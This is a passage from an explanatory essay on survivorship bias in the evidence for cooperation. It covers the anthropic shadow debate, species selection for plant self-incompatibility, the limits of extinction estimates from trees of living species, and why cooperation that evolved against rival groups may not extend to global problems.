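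Thomas adds that it makes no difference whether the past is one's own. He imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and knows all about the history of Earth, and Jack, who lives on Earth. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she can clearly count Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts, and his only extra information is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so he can draw the same conclusion.

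### What the last room's inhabitants should believe

Whether Thomas's reply defeats Rönn depends on how we describe the evidence. Suppose the people in the last room are deciding whether a room's risk of ruin is one in six per generation or one in a thousand. If their evidence is only that some room has lasted 126 generations, it has a 65 per cent chance under the higher risk and is practically certain under the lower, so they have learned very little about which is right. If their evidence is that this particular room has lasted that long, it is more than eight billion times as probable under the lower risk.

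Thomas uses the example of a diet study to show why the difference matters. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns almost nothing about the diet from their long lives. If he picks ten young people on the diet at random and all ten reach 100, he has good evidence for it. Rönn in effect treats Earth as a centenarian whom someone sought out, while Thomas treats it more like a person chosen in advance. Thomas acknowledges that his case rests on a disputed principle about when to match one's beliefs to known chances, but he thinks that rejecting it would cast doubt on ordinary reasoning about coin flips.

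There is another way to reach Thomas's answer. After 126 generations, about one room is still inhabited if the dangerous theory is true, and nearly nine billion are if the safe theory is true. Some philosophers hold that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which more people exist, which would favour the safe theory by the same factor of eight billion. Alexey Turchin (not Peter Turchin, who studies empires) defends the shadow in a 2022 draft, *A Pin and a Balloon*. He replies that every habitable planet may face some minimum level of danger, in which case no amount of survival can show that we live on a safe one.

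He also answers the objection that, if disasters were common, a typical observer would live early, before most of them had struck. The objection is strong for the rooms, which had people in them from the first generation, but weaker for Earth, where nobody could study the past until billions of years had passed.

Thomas seems to have the stronger argument about rates, because Jack and Jill share the relevant facts. But while long survival can show that fatal disasters were rare, it does not show that cooperation was the reason. The record also covers only the dangers that existed at the time. Thomas discusses a calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall that humans were about a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years if the natural extinction risk is one in 100 million a year than if it is about one in 14,000. The calculation excludes risks that people create,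 such as nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century.

Simulations could partly make up for having only one living planet to observe. According to Alexey Turchin, Toby Tyrrell modelled the climates of many Earth-like planets in 2020 and found that chance helped determine which stayed habitable. Rönn thinks the most reliable test of his hypothesis would be detailed simulations of evolution, along with a search for life elsewhere in the solar system.

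### Plants that stop refusing their own pollen

Earth is the only planet with life that we can observe, but biologists can compare thousands of lineages within its history. The nightshade family, which includes potatoes and tomatoes, provides a good test of whether a trait can persist because lineages that have it do better, even though individuals gain by losing it. Many of its plants are self-incompatible, meaning they reject their own pollen. This can be a handicap, because a plant that fertilises itself can set seed with no mate or insect nearby. The family inherited self-incompatibility from ancestors that had it about 90 million years ago. Lineages often lose it and seldom, if ever, regain it.

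Rejecting its own pollen puts a plant at a disadvantage but helps its lineage last, so the trait poses the same kind of problem as cooperation. Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues, in *Species Selection Maintains Self-Incompatibility* (2010), found that an advantage among lineages offset the losses of this trait. Lineages that become able to fertilise themselves go extinct more often, probably because they have less genetic variety to draw on when conditions change. *How rapidly do self‐compatible populations evolve selfing?* cites comparisons in at least four plant families that found the same pattern.

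As an invented example, suppose that one self-incompatible lineage in twenty loses the trait every million years. If both kinds of lineage otherwise did equally well, only about 1 per cent would still have the trait after 90 million years. But if, apart from those losses, self-incompatible lineages increase by 10 per cent every million years while self-fertile ones decline by 5 per cent, the self-incompatible share settles at two thirds, even though lineages keep losing the trait.

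This is group selection, with success measured by the number of groups. Pinker's objection to applying the idea to empires doesn't hold here, because species do split into daughter species that resemble them. Biologists also know that nearly all lineages had the trait at the start. Since lineages often lose it and hardly ever regain it, its survival is evidence that it helped them. Historians can't draw the same conclusion from the survival of food-sharing among people, because nobody knows how often societies gave it up or took it up.

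### Estimating extinction from the living

To show that self-fertile lineages die out more often, rather than split less often, biologists need to estimate extinction rates. Many lineages leave few fossils, so researchers often work from a tree of living species, using differences in DNA to date the branching points. Extinct species are missing from such a tree, but extinction still affects its shape. Recent branches have had less time to die out than older ones, so where extinction is common, a tree should have a surplus of young branches.

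Daniel Rabosky argued in 2010 that this method breaks down when some lineages split faster than others. Jeremy Beaulieu and Brian O'Meara found technical errors in his study and concluded that the method was sound. In *Challenges in the Estimation of Extinction from Molecular Phylogenies* (2015), Rabosky acknowledged the errors but found in new simulations that even modest differences in splitting rates made extinction look higher than it was. This overestimate was worse in larger trees, so collecting more species would not have removed it.

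Louca and Pennell (2020), in *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories*, proved a more general limit. What a complete tree of living species reveals is

visible branching rate = true branching rate × chance that a lineage has living descendants

If the visible rate 20 million years ago is 0.2 branches per lineage per million years, the true rate could have been 0.2 with every lineage leaving living descendants, or 0.4 with half of them doing so. Louca and Pennell showed that for any history of branching and extinction, infinitely many others would produce the same trees with the same probability, so no amount of data on living species could tell them apart. They found two histories with opposite trends over time that fitted a tree of 79,874 seed plants equally well. The odds rule for societies has the same weakness.

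Extinction rates estimated from trees of living species can be absurd. Louca and Pennell (2021), in *Why extinction estimates from extant phylogenies are so often zero*, simulated 500 trees in which extinction was always occurring, and kept the 380 that the usual models fitted well. In 93 of these, the best estimate of the current extinction rate was zero. When they allowed negative rates, which are biologically meaningless, these estimates fell below zero. The best-fitting extinction rate for a real tree of 293 hummingbird species was also negative.

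Their 2020 proof assumes that all lineages alive at a given time share the same rates. Goldberg and colleagues compared two kinds of lineage within one tree, so the proof does not directly overturn their result. We can probably tell from living plants that self-incompatible lineages did better overall, but we would need fossils or other outside evidence to be confident about how much of the difference came from extinction.

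### Why the winners started fast

Palaeontologists have long noticed that large groups of animals and plants seem to begin with a burst of new species and then slow down. They have proposed many causes, including a cooler Earth and changes in how embryos develop. Budd and Mann (*History is written by the victors*, 2018) showed that much of the pattern would appear even without any special cause.

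They worked out what to expect of a group that began with one species 500 million years ago and has 10,000 today. Each species has a constant 0.5 chance of extinction per million years and splits at a very slightly higher rate, 0.5107. Half of all groups with these rates would be gone within about two million years, and only 2.1 per cent would last the full 500 million. A group that starts with one species is like a gambler who starts with one chip, a comparison that Budd and Mann develop in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*. Most are ruined at once, and the few that stay in the game usually had some early luck. The average rate at which a surviving group grows at the very start is

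initial growth rate = (2 − chance of surviving to the present) × splitting rate

In this example, the group's early growth is about 1 new species per species per million years, nearly 100 times the long-run average of 0.0107. Once a group has many species, a few extinctions no longer threaten it, and its growth falls back towards the average. Without the lucky start, the group would have about 210 species today instead of 10,000.

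*Diversification dynamics of total-, stem-, and crown-groups* rejects a further conclusion of Budd and Mann's, that the last common ancestor of a large living group usually appears soon after the group begins. It reports a much wider range of dates when more quantities are allowed to vary by chance. The early burst of growth among survivors depends on simpler reasoning, which applies to states as well as species. Any empire that began small had to get through its most dangerous years, and those that did will tend to show rapid early growth whether or not their people were unusually loyal. Historians therefore can't credit the founders' unity just because great empires expanded fastest under their founders. To find out whether unity helped, they would need to look at small states that started with equally united founders and disappeared.

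### Cooperation with no rival

The history of life also bears on the fourth premise, that the pattern applies to the problems people now care about. Many of these, such as nuclear war and climate change, require cooperation among all societies, but cooperation in the historical record mostly arose within groups that had competitors.

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles examined this connection in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). In their simulations, people could be altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Hostile people gave up the gains from trade. Neither altruism nor hostility would have spread alone under the conditions that Choi and Bowles thought likely for early humans, but the two could spread together, because hostile altruists fought for their groups and helped them win wars. If they are right, human generosity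 within groups and hostility towards outsiders may have evolved together.

Humanity as a whole has no rival group. With only one group, the between-group term of the Price equation is zero, so selection between groups can't offset any advantage that free riders have. States that share a problem such as climate change are much like Peter Turchin's imaginary dukes, since each does better by leaving others to deal with it. But a kingdom with loyal dukes could conquer one that had broken up, whereas no better organised world is competing with ours.

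In his list of transitions, Rönn gives arms races as the threat to present-day nations and puts a question mark in place of a solution. He argues in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* that no state can safely drop out of such races alone, and that the United States and China are now in an arms race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thinks this race is especially dangerous because AI could help design weapons more destructive than any that people could invent without it.

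Cooperation among all societies could still arise without selection among planets. States deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish those that break agreements, and the norm against conquest that Fazal describes arose without such selection. People can also design rules deliberately, as the fishermen of Alanya did. But the fishermen could try again if their first rules failed, because a bad year's fishing did not end the village. A nuclear war might leave nobody able to try a second set of rules. The historical record comes entirely from societies whose failures left others alive, so it offers very little guidance on how often people get such rules right the first time.
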